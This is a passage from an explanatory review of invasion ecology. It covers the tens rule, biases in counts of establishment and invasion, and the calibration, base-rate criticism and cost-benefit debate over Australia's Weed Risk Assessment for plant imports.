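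Williamson later defended his rule with Rodriguez-Cabal and Simberloff in *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain* (2012). They compared their data on introduced birds with those from an earlier study and concluded that missing records of failed introductions had inflated the establishment rate. People are also more likely to report species that become invasive than those that do not, which inflates the rate at which established species become invasive.

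The argument is sound, but its strength depends on how many failures are missing from the record. Ferreira and colleagues counted 560 successes and 641 failures for reptiles. Lowering the success rate to 20 per cent, the upper end of Williamson's range, would take about 1,600 more failures, or two and a half for each one recorded, and lowering it to 10 per cent would take about 4,400, or nearly seven for each one recorded.

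Unrecorded failures in such numbers are quite possible for pet reptiles, which escape one at a time and usually go unnoticed. They are less plausible for large mammals that landowners released for hunting, because people tended to write about those releases. For Jeschke's establishment rate of 79 per cent for mammals to fall to 10 per cent, there would have to be about 33 unrecorded failures for every recorded one, if the average is treated as coming from a single pool of species.

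Two further pieces of evidence support the critics. Reptiles and amphibians established less often in Europe and North America, where Ferreira and colleagues expected the best data, than elsewhere, though still in more than 10 per cent of cases. British records also suggest that failures often go unrecorded. Of the 3,343 non-native species in JNCC's database, 62 per cent have established. This share is probably inflated because species that last are more likely to be recorded. If it were the real success rate, British newcomers of all kinds would establish more often than birds do worldwide.

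Unrecorded failures matter less for the share of established plants that become invasive, because established plants persist and botanists have many chances to find them. At Pfadenhauer and Bradley's rate, 17 of every 100 established plants in an average country are invasive. The rate would fall to 10 per cent only if botanists had overlooked another 70 harmless established species. That may have happened on some tropical islands, but it is very unlikely in countries with long botanical traditions. The criticism is much stronger for small insects and soil animals, which few people look for unless they cause trouble.

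### Delays before a species spreads

The counts also leave out many species that will eventually spread but have not done so yet, which biases them downward. In 1995 the German botanist Ingo Kowarik reported that 184 introduced woody species in Brandenburg, the region around Berlin, had begun to spread an average of 147 years after their introduction. The average was 131 years for shrubs and 170 for trees.

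Kowarik's figures cover only plants that eventually spread, so they do not imply that every garden tree will spread. The true average delay could also be longer, because the data cannot yet include a species that arrived in 1900 and will begin to spread in 2100.

When imports are increasing, the delay between a species' arrival and its establishment can make a count greatly underestimate the establishment rate. Suppose that the total number of species a country has imported doubles every 25 years, and that 40 per cent of species establish, each exactly 50 years after it arrives. Only a quarter of the species will have been there for at least 50 years, so an ecologist who counts them all will find that 10 per cent have established. The ecologist could conclude that the tens rule is correct, even though 40 per cent will eventually establish.

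Hawaii's garden plants have a similar history. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, examined 7,866 ornamental species that people had cultivated there between 1840 and 1999. Only 815 of these had arrived more than 80 years earlier. Separating the older arrivals from the rest gives these rates:

| | All species | Introduced over 80 years ago | Introduced later |
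|---|---|---|---|
| Established in the wild | 5.3% | 31% | 2.4% |
| Weeds | 1.8% | 11% | 0.7% |
| On the state's list of noxious weeds | 0.5% | 3% | 0.2% |

The tens rule predicts that one in ten imported species will escape and one in ten of those will form a lasting population, so 1 per cent of imported species will establish. In Hawaii, the rate was 5 per cent overall and 31 per cent for older arrivals.

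Time may not explain the entire difference. Nineteenth-century gardeners may have preferred hardier plants, and people have had longer to plant the older species widely. Some early imports that died out may also be missing from the lists. Roughly a third of the established plants were weeds among both older and newer arrivals, so in this case delays seem to have affected mainly the steps up to establishment.

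According to *Quantifying levels of biological invasion*, 2,739 of Australia's 26,242 alien plants count as invasive, and botanists predict that a further 5,907 will become weeds. The present share of 10 per cent does not confirm the tens rule, because the total includes plants that have not established. Even if all 26,242 were growing wild, the rule would predict only about 262 invasive species. If the other 5,907 all become weeds as predicted, the invasive share will rise to about a third.

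Some of the delay arises because people recognise invasions late. In 2025, JNCC's experts added the flatworm *Caenoplana variegata* to the list of invasive species and backdated the entry to cover every decade since 2000. To estimate how many invasive species establish each year, the British government's statisticians fit their model only to data from 1920 to 2000 and extend the trend from there, because later arrivals may still be missing from the records.

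### Invasions that collapse

A species can also stop being a problem after it has been counted as one. Argentine ants, which form huge colonies and displace other ants, appeared in New Zealand in 1990 and spread through many towns. Meghan Cooling, Philip Lester and colleagues later resurveyed sites known to have been infested and found that the ants had disappeared or dwindled at 40 per cent of them. In a 2012 paper, they estimated that a population lasted about 14 years on average. Other ants had partly or fully recovered where the Argentine ants had collapsed.

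The causes of these collapses are uncertain. A national tally would not show them, because the ant survived elsewhere in the country and so remained an established, invasive species. Such tallies record whether a species has ever become invasive somewhere in a region, so they can overstate the harm it does there today.

Sometimes a species disappears from a whole country. JNCC reclassified the American bullfrog as absent from Britain in 2024 because nobody had confirmed a sighting since 2018. Efforts to remove the frogs may have contributed to their disappearance. The bullfrog stayed on the indicator's species list. In the 2025 edition, five species on that list were absent during the current decade.

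Delays and collapses bias a count in opposite directions, but nobody has shown that their effects cancel out, and there is no reason to expect them to. The delays in Kowarik's study lasted more than a century, and ecologists have followed very few collapses for long enough to know whether the species will return.

### What the rule can still do

The tens rule's general claim, that most introduced species do not become invasive, has held up better than its numbers. The claim is true of most groups. Mammals are a doubtful case because about half of those introduced became invasive in Jeschke's data, but that share would be lower if the data omit many failed introductions.

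The rule is also still a reasonable first estimate of the share of established plants that do harm on cool mainlands. NE CASC advises managers there to keep assuming about 10 per cent, and managers on islands or in tropical climates to assume 20 per cent or more. The assumed rate also affects how much managers can trust screening results, because a flagged species is more likely to prove invasive where invaders are more common.

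An average establishment rate is useful as a starting point until an assessor knows something relevant about the species. *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds* covers 95 bird species introduced to Taiwan, of which about 38 per cent established. The rate was 59 per cent among the 39 species that had already invaded at least two countries and 23 per cent among the other 56. Applying the overall average to every bird would have underestimated the rate for the first group and overestimated it for the second. The tens rule would have badly underestimated both.

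*Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* describes how some researchers have cited the tens rule to play down the likely impact of introduced species, while others have warned that this is dangerous when nobody knows how many introductions failed. Even if the one-in-ten rate were correct, the argument would be weak, because a low rate still produces many invaders when there are many arrivals.

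*Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi* reports that 17 to 20 new species, including insects, establish in Hawaii every year. If a tenth of them become invasive, as the tens rule predicts, the islands gain about two invasive species a year. At Jeschke and Pyšek's rate of 25 per cent for plants and invertebrates, the islands gain four or five. Over twenty years, the higher rate would mean about 50 more invasive species than the tens rule predicts.

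## Australia's weed screening system and the base-rate objection, 1997 to 2006

In 1997, Australia began using a questionnaire called the Weed Risk Assessment (WRA) to score new plants that people asked to import. In early tests, it sorted about 85 per cent of plants correctly. But Smith (1999) calculated in *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment*, a master's thesis at the University of Adelaide, that 75 to 90 per cent of the plants it rejected would never have become weeds. In this research, a "weed" is an introduced plant that harms farming, other industries or native ecosystems. This matches the sense of "invasive" that refers to harm.

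### Why Australia screens plants at the border

People imported many of Australia's weeds deliberately. Smith reports that 31 per cent of the country's major weeds came in as ornamental plants, 15 per cent for other uses and 18 per cent by accident. Nobody knows how the rest arrived. Lonsdale (2010) reports in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways* that gardeners and farmers brought in 67 per cent of all introduced plants that have established in Australia. Officials could therefore prevent a large share of future weeds by refusing the right import requests.

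Quarantine officials had traditionally concentrated on keeping out known weeds and their close relatives. In 1994, a group of scientists proposed a broader procedure to the Australian Weeds Committee:

1. Check the plant's identity, whether it already grows in Australia, and whether it is on a list of permitted or prohibited species.
2. If the plant is new, assess the risk that it will become a weed, then accept it, reject it or ask for further evaluation.
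3. If the risk is still unclear, study the plant further, possibly by growing it under quarantine.

Assessors use the WRA for the risk assessment in step 2. Paul Pheloung, then at Western Australia's Department of Agriculture, designed it so that an assessor could complete an assessment in a day or less using published information.

### How the questionnaire produces a score

The official question sheet, the Department of Agriculture's *Form B*, has 49 questions in eight groups, the first three on the plant's history and the other five on its biology.

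| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domestication | 3 | Is the species highly domesticated? |
| Climate and distribution | 5 | Does it grow in regions with long dry periods? |
| Weed elsewhere | 5 | Is it a weed of farming or forestry? |
| Undesirable traits | 12 | Does it form dense thickets? |
| Plant type | 4 | Does it live in water? |
| Reproduction | 7 | Can it fertilise itself? |
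| Dispersal | 8 | Do its seeds float? |
| Persistence | 5 | Do its seeds survive in the soil for over a year? |

The assessor answers yes, no or "don't know" to most questions. A yes to a weedy trait usually adds one point, a no subtracts one or changes nothing, and "don't know" scores zero. Some answers count for more. A water plant gets five points, and a highly domesticated plant loses three. A plant gains a point if it can produce seed within a year and loses one if it takes at least four.

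The questions about weediness elsewhere vary in weight. *Workshop exercises and discussion*, a training document from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, explains that a bad record abroad adds more points if the plant suits Australia's climate, because it is then more likely to behave the same way there. A plant with no record of establishing abroad despite repeated introductions counts as a lower risk, because it has had chances to spread.

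The assessor must answer at least ten questions, spread across three sections of the sheet, and then adds up the points. The Department of Agriculture's *Weed Risk Assessment system* gives these cut-offs:

| Total score | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Accept |
| 1 to 6 | Reject, pending further evaluation |
| Above 6 | Reject |

Missing information tends to count against a plant, which puts the burden of proof on the importer. An answer of "don't know" scores zero, where "no" would often have subtracted a point, and an assessor who has not run a computer analysis of the climate must assume the best possible match. Smith calculated that a typical import request starts with five points because the plant suits the climate and people like to spread it, and gets a sixth if the plant produces viable seed. The total falls below 1 only if reassuring answers to the remaining questions outnumber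 worrying ones by at least five. In the test data, accepted plants had more questions answered than rejected ones.

The Hawaii-Pacific Weed Risk Assessment Project's *Download Assessments* lists scores from a version of the WRA for Pacific islands. Mulga, *Acacia aneura*, a small tree from the dry interior of Australia, scored 10 and is rated high risk. Under the Australian guidelines, it would gain points because it is a woody plant that fixes nitrogen, grows in places with long dry periods, produces viable seed and has weedy relatives. Glossy abelia, a common garden hybrid, scored −13 and is rated low risk. A score that low requires many answers that subtract points. For example, a plant loses up to eight points if it spreads in none of the eight ways listed under dispersal.

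### The calibration on 370 plants

To set the cut-offs, Pheloung asked ecologists, botanists and agronomists to score plants they knew, treating each as if it had not yet reached Australia. Twelve scientists then rated the same plants as serious weeds, minor weeds or harmless. Pheloung kept the 370 species that at least two of the twelve had rated, and published the results with Peter Williams and Stephan Halloy in 1999.

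| Panel's rating | Species | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Serious weed | 139 | The WRA accepted none |
| Minor weed | 147 | It accepted 16% |
| Harmless | 84 | It rejected 7% outright |

The system held 29 per cent of all the plants for further evaluation. Two simpler systems stopped serious weeds about as well, but one rejected 26 per cent of the harmless plants outright, and the other left 39 per cent of all plants undecided.

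The perfect result for serious weeds is less impressive than it looks, because Pheloung set the cut-off for acceptance low enough to exclude every serious weed in the sample. Scores for weeds and harmless plants overlapped, so no cut-off could separate them completely. The cut-off for rejection was also a compromise. Lowering it by one point would have reduced the undecided share from 29 to 22 per cent but raised the share of harmless plants rejected from 7 to 15 per cent.

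Points for the plants' history and climate had a correlation of 0.62 with the panel's ratings, compared with 0.50 for reproduction, dispersal and persistence, and 0.44 for undesirable traits. This fits the finding from other groups of organisms that invasion history predicts better than individual traits. The plants' biology still added some information, since the total score had a higher correlation, 0.69, than any of its parts.

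Smith reanalysed the data and counted a weed as caught if the system rejected it or held it for evaluation. By this standard, "screening accuracy" was 85 per cent. But the system accepted only 54 per cent of harmless plants, because it held many of them for evaluation.

These figures also depend on who decides what a weed is. Smith replaced the panel's ratings with published weed lists and found that the panel had disagreed about half of the 134 plants counted as harmless under the lists. Measured against the lists, screening accuracy fell to 76 per cent, and the share of harmless plants accepted fell to 40 per cent.

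### From accuracy to predictive value

How far an official can trust a rejection depends on the test's sensitivity, *s*, its specificity, *c*, and the base rate, *b*. Among all candidate plants, a share *s* × *b* are weeds that the test flags, and a share (1 − *c*) × (1 − *b*) are harmless plants that it flags by mistake. The predictive value of a flag is the first share divided by the sum of both:

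predictive value = *sb* / [*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)]

In a worked example, Smith assumes that 2 per cent of 1,000 proposed imports would become weeds, and that the test correctly classifies 85 per cent of the weeds and 85 per cent of the harmless plants.

| | Future weeds | Harmless plants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rejected** | 17 | 147 | 164 |
| **Accepted** | 3 | 833 | 836 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

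Only 17 of the 164 rejected plants, about 10 per cent, would have become weeds. Acceptances are much more reliable, since only 3 of the 836 accepted plants, about 0.4 per cent, become weeds. The test classifies 850 plants correctly in all. An official who admitted every plant without screening would be right about 980 but would let in all 20 weeds, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a test for something rare.

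The same test gives very different results at other base rates:

| Base rate | Rejected plants that are weeds | Accepted plants that are weeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 5.6% | 25% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 39% | 1.9% |
| 25% | 65% | 5.6% |
| 77% | 95% | 38% |

The last row has the same share of weeds as Pheloung's sample. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a test can be correct in about 95 per cent of its rejections in such a sample but wrong in about 90 per cent of them at the border. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed 1 − *b*, where *b* is the base rate, for most rejections to be correct. That threshold is 98 per cent at a base rate of 2 per cent, and about 94 per cent at a base rate of 5.6 per cent.

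The ecologist Michael Crawley had called attempts to predict the outcome of an introduction futile, while other researchers were publishing high accuracy rates. Lonsdale argues that both sides were right, and that the base rate could account for much of the discrepancy.

### Which base rate to use

Smith had no reliable count of Australia's plant imports, so estimated the base rate from published figures, with a likely range of 2 to 5.6 per cent. For both ends of the range, Smith assumed that 20 per cent of deliberately imported species establish, the highest rate Williamson allowed for a single step of the tens rule. The lower end is based on 10 per cent of established plants becoming weeds, and the upper end on 28 per cent, a rate that other researchers had found for South African plants in Australia.

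The evidence justifies a wider range. At one pest per thousand imports, as the tens rule implies, fewer than 1 per cent of rejections would be correct. But some groups have much higher rates. In 1994, Lonsdale reported that 13 per cent of 463 grasses and legumes introduced to northern Australia as tropical pasture plants had become weeds. At that rate, about 46 per cent of rejections would be correct. Many of the counts in the previous section also suggest that base rates are higher than ecologists assumed in the 1990s. If so, Smith's example exaggerates the problem.

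The assumption of 85 per cent accuracy for both kinds of plant matters too. Smith noted that the WRA rejected only 70 per cent of weeds outright and accepted only 54 per cent of harmless plants, and that these figures would make the result far worse. At a base rate of 2 per cent, they imply 14 real weeds among about 465 rejected plants, or 3 per cent. (The thesis gives the total as about 550, which does not follow from its own rates.)

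That calculation is too harsh, because it treats plants held for evaluation inconsistently. It counts such a plant as missed if it is a weed and as rejected if it is harmless. Treating all of them the same way gives these results for 1,000 imports, again with 20 future weeds:

| Plants held for evaluation count as | Weeds rejected | Harmless plants rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
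| Rejected | about 18 | about 451 | 4% |
| Not rejected | about 14 | about 69 | 17% |

Smith's 10 per cent lies between the two. The true figure depends on what happens to the undecided plants, and Smith doubted that further evaluation could settle many cases without being slow, expensive and, if done in Australia, hazardous. The thesis recommended dropping the middle category and having the system accept or reject every plant.

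### When to follow a warning that is probably wrong

A warning can be worth following even if it is usually mistaken. Smith borrowed an example from the physicist Robert Matthews, about a forecaster who is right on 90 per cent of days in a place where it rains on 1 per cent of them. In 1,000 days, the forecaster correctly predicts rain on 9 and wrongly predicts it on 99. Carrying an umbrella when rain is forecast is still worthwhile if getting wet is more than 11 times as bad as carrying one for nothing.

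In a 1999 paper on when to ignore such advice, Smith, Lonsdale and Jim Fortune used decision theory, which weighs the costs of possible mistakes by their probabilities, to analyse plant screening. Suppose that admitting a weed costs *W*, refusing a useful plant costs *U*, and a flagged plant has a probability *p* of being a weed. Admitting the plant has an expected cost of *p* × *W*, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *U*. Refusing is better when the first is larger, that is, when

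*W* / *U* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

The right-hand side is the number of false alarms for each correct flag. In Smith's example it is 147 / 17, or about 8.6. An official should refuse a plant that the WRA flags only if admitting a weed does more than 8.6 times as much harm as refusing a useful plant.

This break-even ratio falls as weeds become more common, from about 3 at a base rate of 5.6 per cent to 1.6 at 10 per cent and 0.5 at 25 per cent. At 25 per cent, refusing a flagged plant makes sense even if losing a useful plant costs somewhat more than admitting a weed.

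The test is also useful only up to a limit. It accepts 833 harmless plants for every 3 weeds, a ratio of about 278. If admitting a weed does more than 278 times as much harm as losing a useful plant, the official should refuse even the plants that the test clears, so testing is pointless. If it does between 8.6 and 278 times as much harm, the official does best by following the test's results.

Suppose that admitting a weed does 20 times as much harm as losing a useful plant. Admitting all 1,000 plants lets in 20 weeds, which is as bad as losing 400 useful plants. Following the test lets in 3 weeds, equivalent to 60 lost plants, and keeps out 147 useful ones, for a total of 207. The test cuts the loss almost in half, although nine out of ten of its warnings are wrong. If a weed does only 5 times as much harm, the total is 100 for admitting everything and 162 for following the test, so ignoring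 the test is better.

The rule also assumes that every harmless plant is useful. In Lonsdale's pasture study, fewer than 1 per cent of the introduced species became useful pasture plants without also causing weed problems. If the same rate applied to the 147 harmless plants in the example, refusing them would lose only one or two useful ones. The assumption is more reasonable for ornamental plants, because people presumably want to buy them.

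### Uncertainty about the base rate

The WRA's designer, Pheloung, and one of its critics, Lonsdale, then worked on the problem with Peter Caley. In research published between 2004 and 2006, they converted each WRA score into a probability that the plant would become a weed. They treated the base rate as uncertain, with a most likely value of 2 per cent, an average of about 5 per cent and a 1 per cent chance that it was above 17 per cent.

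They drew a base rate from this range and created an artificial sample by picking weeds and harmless plants from the original 370 at that rate. They then fitted a curve relating a plant's score to its probability of being a weed. They repeated this process 1,000 times, so that the spread of the curves reflected uncertainty about both the base rate and the test.

A score of 1, the lowest at which the WRA holds a plant for evaluation, corresponded to a probability of about 2 per cent of being a weed. A score of 5 corresponded to 6.4 per cent, but the 95 per cent uncertainty interval ran from zero to 26.3 per cent. By the rule above, refusing a plant that scores 5 is worthwhile if a weed costs at least 15 times as much as a lost useful plant. If the true probability were 26.3 per cent, the ratio would be only about 3. Lonsdale notes that uncertainty about the base rate makes the predictions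 uncertain too.

Caley and colleagues also found that Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune had treated every plant the WRA did not accept as equally suspect, although the probability of a false alarm depended strongly on the score. In Pheloung's sample, at almost every score above 7, all the plants were weeds. Rejecting a plant that scores 20 is therefore much less likely to be a mistake than rejecting one that scores 2, but an official who sees only the word "reject" cannot tell the difference.

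They did not think a low predictive value was enough reason to abandon the WRA. A government that will not accept even a 1 in 20 chance of importing a weed can consistently refuse plants that will probably turn out to be harmless. They concluded that the WRA's cut-offs made sense if admitting a weed by mistake is very costly.

### Why the accuracy figures may be too high

All of these calculations take the WRA's measured accuracy as given. Lonsdale, drawing on a 2001 paper with Smith, lists several ways tests of screening systems can go wrong. Medical researchers had already encountered most of them when evaluating tests for disease.

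The choice of test plants is one source of error. Researchers often test a system on some of the species they used to design it, and that set may contain a disproportionate share of severe weeds and obviously harmless plants, which are easier to tell apart than the doubtful cases in between. Pheloung used the same 370 plants to set the cut-offs and to report the error rates. All of them already grew in Australia, so the calibration tested whether the WRA could separate weeds from other plants that had reached the country. Officials must also judge plants that would die out soon after they arrived, and Australia has no reliable records of those failures.

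Assessors may also know beforehand which species are weeds in Australia. In a medical trial, the person who reads a scan should not know which patients are ill, and Lonsdale argues that the same precaution matters when a test relies on judgement. Pheloung told assessors to score Australia's worst weeds only on their behaviour abroad, but they still knew how those plants behaved in Australia. An assessor who has seen a shrub overrun Queensland may be quicker to decide that it "forms dense thickets".

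Researchers sometimes drop species they cannot find enough information about, but a border official must decide on every plant. Pheloung's sample also favoured familiar species, because at least two panel members had to know a plant well enough to rate it. New imports are likely to be more obscure, and the test would not have shown whether the WRA works less well on obscure plants.

Another problem is that researchers may measure a plant's traits after it has invaded. Without its native enemies, a plant may grow much larger and produce far more seed than it did in its native range. An assessor who counts the seeds of a plant already growing in Australia is using evidence that would not have existed when the plant was first proposed for import.

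Smith measured how the WRA's results varied by plant family. Grasses and daisies make up about a third of Australia's official list of noxious weeds and made up 40 per cent of the test plants. The WRA adds a point for any grass. When published lists determined which plants counted as weeds, it accepted none of the harmless grasses or daisies, though the sample contained few of them. It also did poorly with legumes, rejecting only 40 per cent of the weedy ones and accepting only 28 per cent of the harmless ones.

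When Smith treated each species as independent evidence, 18 questions distinguished weeds from harmless plants. After Smith corrected for how closely the plants were related, only two still did so in all three of the large plant groups examined: whether people spread the seeds by accident and whether water carries them. The total score, however, still rose with weediness in each of the three groups, so the WRA does more than identify weedy families, although Smith found no clear relationship within the legumes.

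This suggests that many questions add little. Lonsdale cites a 2006 study by Caley and Petra Kuhnert which found that a much shorter list of questions was almost as accurate. *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation* also found the family pattern in practice, with plants of the grass and goosefoot families the most likely to be rejected and palms among the most likely to be accepted. These outcomes alone cannot show whether the system was biased, because grasses may be riskier than palms.

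Delays in the spread of plants can make a screening system look less accurate than it is. Some plants begin to spread only after a century or more, as Kowarik found in Brandenburg, so a plant that the panel considered harmless in the 1990s may still become a weed. If the WRA rejected such a plant, the test would have counted a correct warning as a false alarm. Most of the other flaws on Lonsdale's list tend to make a system look more accurate, but nobody has measured their combined effect on the WRA.

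Lonsdale describes a fairer test. Researchers would identify a large group of newly introduced species, find out which became weeds, and take a random sample of the weeds and the harmless plants. Different people would then score the sample with a system designed using other species. To avoid mistaking slow invaders for harmless plants, they might have to wait more than a century.

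## The dispute over whether imperfect screening is worth using, 2007 to 2016

A fair test of the WRA might take more than a century, and meanwhile officials had to keep ruling on import requests. From 2007, ecologists and economists argued over whether screening with a flawed tool was better than not screening at all. Defenders of the WRA estimated the cost of its mistakes, while critics doubted that assessors could measure those costs, or that the questionnaire added much to what people already knew about a plant.

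### The economic case for screening

Keller, Lodge and Finnoff (2007), in *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*, compared Australia's screening programme with a policy of admitting every plant. In their model, a country that screens plants loses the trade in every plant it refuses, including many harmless ones, but avoids the damage that the invaders among them would have done. They added up both amounts over periods from 10 to 500 years, because people rarely eradicate an invader and its costs last a long time.

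The model covered ornamental plants. O'Donnell (2006), in *More aggressive import screening is cost-effective, says study*, reported its main inputs in US dollars:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Introduced plants that become invasive | 5.4% |
| Value of the ornamental plant industry | about $4 billion |
| Part of that value from imported plants | about $2.5 billion |
| Damage from invasive plants | just over $2 billion |
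| Cost of screening | under $300,000 |

Screening paid for itself in just over ten years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator*, a later paper on Australian weeds, estimates the saving at up to 1.8 billion Australian dollars over 50 years.

The length of the period matters because refusing a plant costs nurseries sales at once, while the damage it prevents may begin years later. Suppose the plants refused in one year would have earned $7 million a year, and one of them would have become a weed after ten years and then done $14 million of damage a year. After ten years, the country has lost $70 million in trade and avoided no damage. After twenty years, the loss and the saving are both $140 million, and after that the saving is larger.

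Keller and colleagues deliberately used low estimates of damage and high estimates of the value of trade. Most of the damage in their model was spending on herbicides, and the model left out lost recreation and the time people spend pulling weeds. For comparison, the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Reasons for the WRA system* cites an estimate that weeds cost farming alone over 4 billion Australian dollars a year.

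*New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs* (2006) gives a less conservative figure for the WRA's accuracy, nearly 90 per cent, which could be too high for the reasons Lonsdale listed. The saving is also a projection from a model, since nobody can count the weeds Australia kept out.

### Accuracy outside Australia

Pheloung had set the WRA's cut-offs using plants already in Australia, so the system might have worked only there. *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008) compared its results in six regions. Researchers have tried it in places including Hawaii, Florida, the Czech Republic and Japan's Bonin Islands.

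Gordon (2008) reported in *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* that, on average, the WRA rejected 90 per cent of major invaders, accepted 70 per cent of non-invaders, and held 27 per cent of species for further evaluation. A short second round of screening cut that last figure to 10 per cent.

Similar results on tropical islands and in temperate countries are good evidence that the WRA measures something general. But a single average hides differences between the tests. *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system* found that they differed in the proportion of weeds among the test plants and in how much evidence assessors needed before answering a question. Like Pheloung's calibration, the tests relied on plants whose behaviour was already known.

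Lodge told O'Donnell, "We can identify 80 to 95 percent of species that will become harmful." That figure describes the sensitivity of screening, not the share of rejected species that would be harmful. At a base rate of 5.4 per cent, 1,000 proposed imports would include 54 invaders. If the WRA performed at Gordon's averages and plants held for evaluation counted as refused, it would stop about 49 of the invaders along with 284 harmless plants, so only 15 per cent of its refusals would be correct.

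### What the result depends on

The defenders accepted that false alarms usually outnumber correct flags, but argued that each invader does far more damage than a typical import is worth. If 5.4 per cent of imported species cause all of the $2 billion of damage in O'Donnell's report, the average invader costs about 15 times the value of the average import. Refusing 333 plants to stop 49 invaders would then give up trade worth 333 average imports and avoid damage worth more than 700. This is only a rough check, because it assumes that the damage and trade totals cover the same plants over the same period.

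Lodge, Simonin and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Analysis and Bioeconomics of Invasive Species to Inform Policy and Management*, gave a second reason why refusals cost little. In the markets they had in mind, a lack of choice does not limit what consumers spend, so an extra species adds very little to total sales. This seems reasonable for garden plants, since a gardener who cannot buy one shrub will probably buy another. But a farmer who wants a particular crop may have no good substitute.

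*Cost-sensitive risk assessment for invasive plants in the United States* (2017), a presentation from the California Invasive Plant Council, estimates that a plant species is worth between $281,000 and $410,000 in trade and that an invasion costs between $6.4 million and $9.3 million. Dividing the trade value by the cost of an invasion gives the highest risk worth accepting. On these figures it is about 4 per cent, so an official should refuse a plant that has a 95 per cent chance of being harmless.

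The statistical model in that presentation caught only 59 per cent of weeds and wrongly flagged 23 per cent of other plants. Even so, the expected gain from using it was between $100,000 and $140,000 per species. With the same costs and error rates, screening would break even at a base rate of about 1.8 per cent and lose money below that.

Keller and colleagues expected screening to pay even better for animals than for plants, because introduced animals become invasive more often. A 2011 study in *Ecological Economics* was the first to estimate the net benefit of screening wild animals, using reptiles and amphibians imported into the United States. UC Davis' *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows* reports a net benefit of about $54,000 to $141,000 per species. This supports the claim that screening pays, but the range overlaps with the one for plants, so it does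 not show that screening pays better for animals. The estimate also assumes that the species that establish do a moderate amount of harm, and a different assumption would change it.

### Hulme's objections

Philip Hulme, an ecologist at Lincoln University in New Zealand, questioned whether assessors knew enough to make such calculations. In *Weed risk assessment* (2012), he reviewed statistical models, scoring systems and expert judgement, and found serious problems with all three.

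One problem was the lack of an objective measure of harm. In *Invasive species risks*, a talk to European food safety officials later that year, Hulme (2012) pointed out that researchers often use the size of a species' range as a stand-in for its impact, although the two may be unrelated. Ricciardi and Cohen had found much the same for rate of spread. Hulme wanted a measure more like the scales for earthquakes and hurricanes. It would have to record how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, and how long it takes to appear.

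Hulme also argued that ecosystems are too complex for a single national score. The same plant can be a serious weed in one district and harmless in another, and its effects can change over time. *TEASIng apart alien-species risk assessments*, a 2012 review that Hulme co-wrote, covered more than 300 publications and found that 78 per cent of the quantitative studies estimated only one component of the risk, most often establishment. Scoring systems like the WRA covered more components, but with cruder methods.

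A single score can also hide how little the assessor knows. Hulme distinguished familiar invaders in familiar settings, where statistics may work well, from effects that nobody has anticipated, such as evolution after a species arrives. Assessors can estimate probabilities for familiar invaders, but for unanticipated effects Hulme recommended precaution and planning for several possible futures. The accelerating spread of Australia's cane toads would have been one such effect.

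Finally, Hulme thought that experts' biases affected their answers. In a 2008 study by Roger Cousens, different experts scored canola with the WRA, and their totals ranged from 1 to 19. The lowest total meant holding the plant for evaluation, and the highest meant rejecting it.

Hulme suggested several remedies for these faults, including realistic base rates and training for assessors, but argued that even an improved system might predict no better than a plant's invasion history and the match between its home climate and the new one.

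Lodge and colleagues describe Keller's test of a screening method that uses only those two kinds of evidence. Keller applied the method to 154 freshwater fishes introduced to the continental United States, using what people could have known when each species was first recorded there.

| What happened to the fish | Share the method would have flagged |
|---|---|
| It failed to establish | 16% |
| It established with no impact | 22% |
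| It established with minor impacts | 62% |
| It established with major impacts | 74% |

The result supports Hulme's suspicion that much of the useful information lies in these two predictors. But a two-question method is still a cheap way to screen imports. If it predicted invasions as well as the WRA, officials could drop most of the questionnaire and still screen plants at the border. The WRA's better results against major invaders came from plants in other places, so a proper comparison would use both methods on the same species.

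Hulme's *Weed risk assessment* concludes that screening is usually too inaccurate at low base rates, even after allowing for the costs and benefits of each decision. This conflicts directly with the economic studies. The disagreement depends largely on how low the base rate is. If one import in a thousand is an invader, a test with Gordon's averages would refuse about 330 harmless plants for each invader it stopped, far more than the economic estimates could justify. If 5.4 per cent of imports are invaders, it would refuse about six.

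The higher rate is easier to defend for plants that people import on purpose. An even larger share of Hawaii's older garden plants became weeds. Hulme's own slides show documented ecological harm from 5.6 per cent of Europe's introduced land plants, although that list probably omits many imports that never escaped. On present evidence, the economists' assumed base rate looks more realistic than the tens rule's one in a thousand.

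### Preparing for invasions instead of predicting them

Hulme proposed moving effort from the border to managing plants after they arrive, using scenario planning. Managers would describe several possible futures, state what is uncertain in each, and prepare for all of them. For example, a park authority might plan for the possibilities that a garden shrub stays in towns, spreads along rivers after a flood, or becomes invasive as winters warm. It would then watch for early signs of each and adjust its response as it learned more.

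Weeds suit this approach because people can survey them quickly and because many grow wild for a long time before they spread, which gives managers a chance to find them. The approach also covers "sleeper weeds", plants that may become invasive later but that border screening can't address because they are already in the country. Hulme wanted managers to combine this monitoring with work to make vulnerable ecosystems more resilient.

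The long delays can also work against early detection. Australia has about 3,300 established introduced plants, according to the Department of Agriculture, and managers cannot watch all of them closely for a century. They would have to choose which to watch, and that again requires prediction. Nurseries may also sell a plant across the country during the delay.

Lodge and colleagues conclude that prevention has the greatest long-term net benefit. They regard later action as generally harder and more expensive, although they list successes in removing established mammals from islands, and a seaweed and cordgrass from coastal habitats. Their argument is strongest for plants that people import deliberately, because an official knows which species is coming and can refuse it. Hulme's approach is more useful for stowaways that nobody identifies in advance.

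According to a summary of the 2012 paper, Hulme conceded that the chance of correctly banning a weed probably outweighs the cost of assessing it. This is a limited concession, because that cost includes the assessor's work but not the trade lost to false alarms.

### Crops that scored like weeds

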